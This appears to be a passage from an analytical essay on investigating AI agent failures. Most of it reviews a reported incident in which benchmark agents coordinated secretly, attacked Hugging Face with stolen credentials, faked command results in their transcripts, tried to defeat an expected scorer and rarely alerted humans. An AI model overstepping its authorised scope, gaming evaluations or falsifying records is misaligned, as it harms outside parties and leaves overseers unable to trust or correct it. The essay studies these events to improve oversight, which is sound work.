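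The formula also shows why gradual causes are difficult to find. The scores add up to the total change in log probability. Suppose 20 components contribute equally to raising the probability of an unsafe action from 1% to 50%. Each one then multiplies the probability by only about 1.2, so small errors in the estimates determine which component ranks first, even though none was more important than the others.

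Removing one component at a time can miss a cause when another can take its place, as the web study shows. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same selector value before. When the researchers corrupted the list of actions, the agent could still copy the value from the record of its earlier steps, so the list appeared unimportant in these cases.

Mistakes also leave a record that influences later steps. In the software runs, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. Some of this difference is probably because errors cluster in hard tasks. But if an agent writes a false belief into its notes or breaks a file, the error will affect it again later, and steering one later action won't correct the notes or repair the file.

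Researchers could change several steps together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. They could also compare many trajectories, as Yan and colleagues did, which can reveal a gradual trend but not the cause of one failure. Aghzal and colleagues recommend tracking the model's beliefs across steps to see when a plan becomes fixed. Probes are the obvious tool for this, and Google DeepMind's team reports that probes with attention heads work particularly well on long texts. But an agent's context changes with every page it opens, and a different list format was enough to weaken the probes in the web study. Before using a probe to determine when an agent made a decision, researchers would have to check that the probe's score isn't changing only because the context has changed.

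## Reading the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of them were running an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

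Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to explain something nobody had planned, mostly from what the agents had written, whereas researchers had designed the blackmail and shutdown scenarios and could run them again. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside investigation of the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

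### How complete the records were

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they picked messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. OpenAI repeated this check with about 300 messages about the attack and found the writers of only a quarter. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule meant to include every agent that used the main message board.

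With the larger set, Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them, and another six to an agent but not to a specific action. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 is slightly too small to establish that figure, but it shows that few agents were missing from the dataset. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so they estimate that the dataset recorded a little over 90% of the board's activity.

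They also had to work out when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They used clock readings that the agents happened to encounter and estimated the times in between. When they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds. But where clock readings were sparse, an estimate could be wrong by hours, so the order of some events is uncertain.

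The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had made some transcripts show false results for the commands they ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such results. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler examples. A separate search found no agents planning to manipulate their written reasoning. In this incident, the reasoning may therefore have been more trustworthy in places than the record of actions, which is normally more reliable.

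### A language model read most of the transcripts

Three people could not read this much text, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran twelve searches, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. In each, Sol went through every part of every transcript, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators also read many messages and selected passages themselves. They used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

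The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for false command results missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Searches also returned false positives, so counts not checked by hand could be too high or too low.

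Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, an error that matters especially for questions about motive. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description to a private Hugging Face repository, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

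Sol was also reading about other copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. They think a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though no human could have done the work in the time available.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

An agent passes an ExploitGym task by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks were not solved by any model. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which is strong evidence that impossible tasks helped cause the incident.

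Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they believed that a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the flags. Instead, they spent the following days trying to get past the check they expected, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

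To study motives, the investigators had analysis agents examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
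| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agent had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer about 60% of the time and obtaining solutions or other agents' records about 30% of the time. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

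This differs from earlier accounts. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report still describes them as trying to cheat "by finding the solutions online". The table cannot settle the disagreement, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have mentioned both the scorer and solutions or records, and a record of another agent's attempt could be useful for either purpose. The investigators also did not have time to check the labels in detail.

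The agents' situation is better evidence for METR's account. Many were convinced that their task had no solution, and they could already produce the flag, so an answer key would have been of little use to them. If the agents mainly wanted answers, developers could try to prevent similar attacks by keeping answers out of reach. But if they mainly wanted to satisfy an imaginary check, telling them how scoring worked might have removed much of their reason to attack, though not their willingness to do it.

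Another weakness of the sample is that all 100 agents joined, so a reason that nearly all of them gave might have been just as common among agents that stayed out. Few agents that stayed out were available for comparison, because over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part.

Some agents also risked ruining their own task by running experiments to give the others information. Actions that require a sacrifice are usually better evidence of a motive than words. But many of these agents believed they had already failed, because an illegitimate flag had appeared in their transcripts. One wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." They thought they had little left to lose, so their experiments are weaker evidence of a motive to help than they seem.

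### Agents that recognised the problem and continued

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the task. This makes the attack harder to explain by the kind of confusion seen in the shutdown study, where Gemini often wondered whether the shutdown warning was part of a puzzle.

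It is not clear how often agents recognised the problem. The search for such statements covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, and the investigators do not give a count. Nearly every established user of the board joined the attack, but nobody knows how many of them had first written that they shouldn't.

Such concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers but continued to use stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. Wijk and colleagues found that such restraint was rare.

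A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. According to an analysis agent, some thought it wasn't their job, some saw no way to do it, and some treated the message board as the authority to report to.

The agents wrote about fooling the scorer and getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. This fits Nanda's view that complicated sabotage requires written reasoning. But searching the agents' reasoning would miss any intention they didn't write down, so the rarity of such passages is weak evidence that they had no wish to deceive people.

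### What the traces establish and what they suggest

The transcripts show that the agents believed a scorer would read their work. The agents expressed this belief in both their messages and their reasoning, and it explains why they kept going after they could produce the flags. The transcripts also show that at least some agents had identified the attack as out of scope before they took part.

The reasoning traces only suggest why those agents continued, and an explanation given afterwards can sound convincing without identifying what caused the decision. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that it is tempting to say such an agent cared more about succeeding than about staying within its authorisation. If the agent had stopped, an observer could just as easily have said that it understood and respected the limit.

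The agent that wrote "peers doing it" might have joined because others had, because its task was impossible, or for a reason it never wrote down. In response to Cotra's personal post about the incident on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, one reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that. Most of the reasons in the table are compatible with this explanation, but that isn't enough to confirm it.

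### Tests that could have separated the explanations

Neither report describes any study of the models' activations. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident, so they could not resample its reasoning as Macar and colleagues had done with the blackmail traces. They had access to GPT-5.6 Sol and could in principle have experimented on it, but it might not have behaved like the main model.

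OpenAI did run one causal test, using an evaluation it built to measure how often a model tries to compromise outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the system prompt and surrounding software from one of its products could reduce the rate of such attempts to less than 1% of the original, so the behaviour depends heavily on the setup. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result does not show which one mattered. The report also does not name the model tested.

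The prompt encourages a model to stay within bounds, but many agents in the incident apparently already knew they should. If the prompt caused the improvement, it probably did more than inform the model of a limit. A model may follow an explicit instruction more reliably than its own inference about what the user wants. This would resemble Gemini's response to clearer instructions in the shutdown study.

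OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had larger reasoning budgets. Because OpenAI set these budgets, the comparison is closer to an experiment than reading transcripts is. However, an agent with a larger budget also has more time to find the board by chance, so the result does not show that persistence was the cause.

Other experiments could have tested motive more directly. Researchers could place agents in a simulated copy of the environment and tell half of them that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents joined the attack as often as the rest, that would be evidence against METR's explanation. Hiding how many others had joined would show how far agents were following one another. Resampling from just before "peers doing it" would show whether that thought affected the agent's decision to join. The new runs could be fairly short, because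 agents that arrived during the attack usually joined it quickly.

Internal tools would be most useful for finding what the agents did not write down. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* suggests looking for a representation of the limits on what an agent may do. Researchers could check whether its strength predicts when an agent stops, including on different tasks and with different wording, and then alter it to see whether that changes how likely the agent is to cross the limit. They could use the same method to look for an unwritten intention to deceive people. They would have reason to be cautious about the results, because in the post's tiny model, which was trained to add three-digit numbers, some components that appeared to explain the arithmetic failed when tested in a new setting.

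A monitor can be useful even if none of these questions is answered. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI was judging with hindsight and gives no rate of false alarms. People also have to act on an alert. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Monitoring also depends on the reasoning being readable, and readability is already a concern with GPT-6 Astra.

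### The role of training and the terms of access

Even a complete account of the agents' reasoning in July would not explain where their habits came from. Before the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, METR had called for inquiries that trace misbehaviour to specific training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The origin of the agents' habits was outside the investigation's scope, so the only evidence on it comes from OpenAI.

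OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from millions of rollouts in past training and evaluation runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use. For example, one agent had to set a particular time for a post on a local website, but the site did not allow this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common throughout the run, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

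These trends make it likely that training reinforced the habits behind the attack. To confirm this, OpenAI could repeat part of the training without rewarding such behaviour and see whether the resulting model still joined the attack. OpenAI reports no such experiment.

OpenAI also controlled much of what outsiders could learn. It set the dates the investigation covered, could remove any information that was not already public, and allowed the published report at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Readers have to rely on the investigators' paraphrases for the rest. Wijk and colleagues say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. One of the removals they note concerns how the main model was trained and used. They also acknowledge that, while drafting, they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators,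 but they stand by their claims.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for these terms. The commenter wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. They thought legislators should consider requiring this for incidents above a certain severity if companies would not offer it voluntarily.
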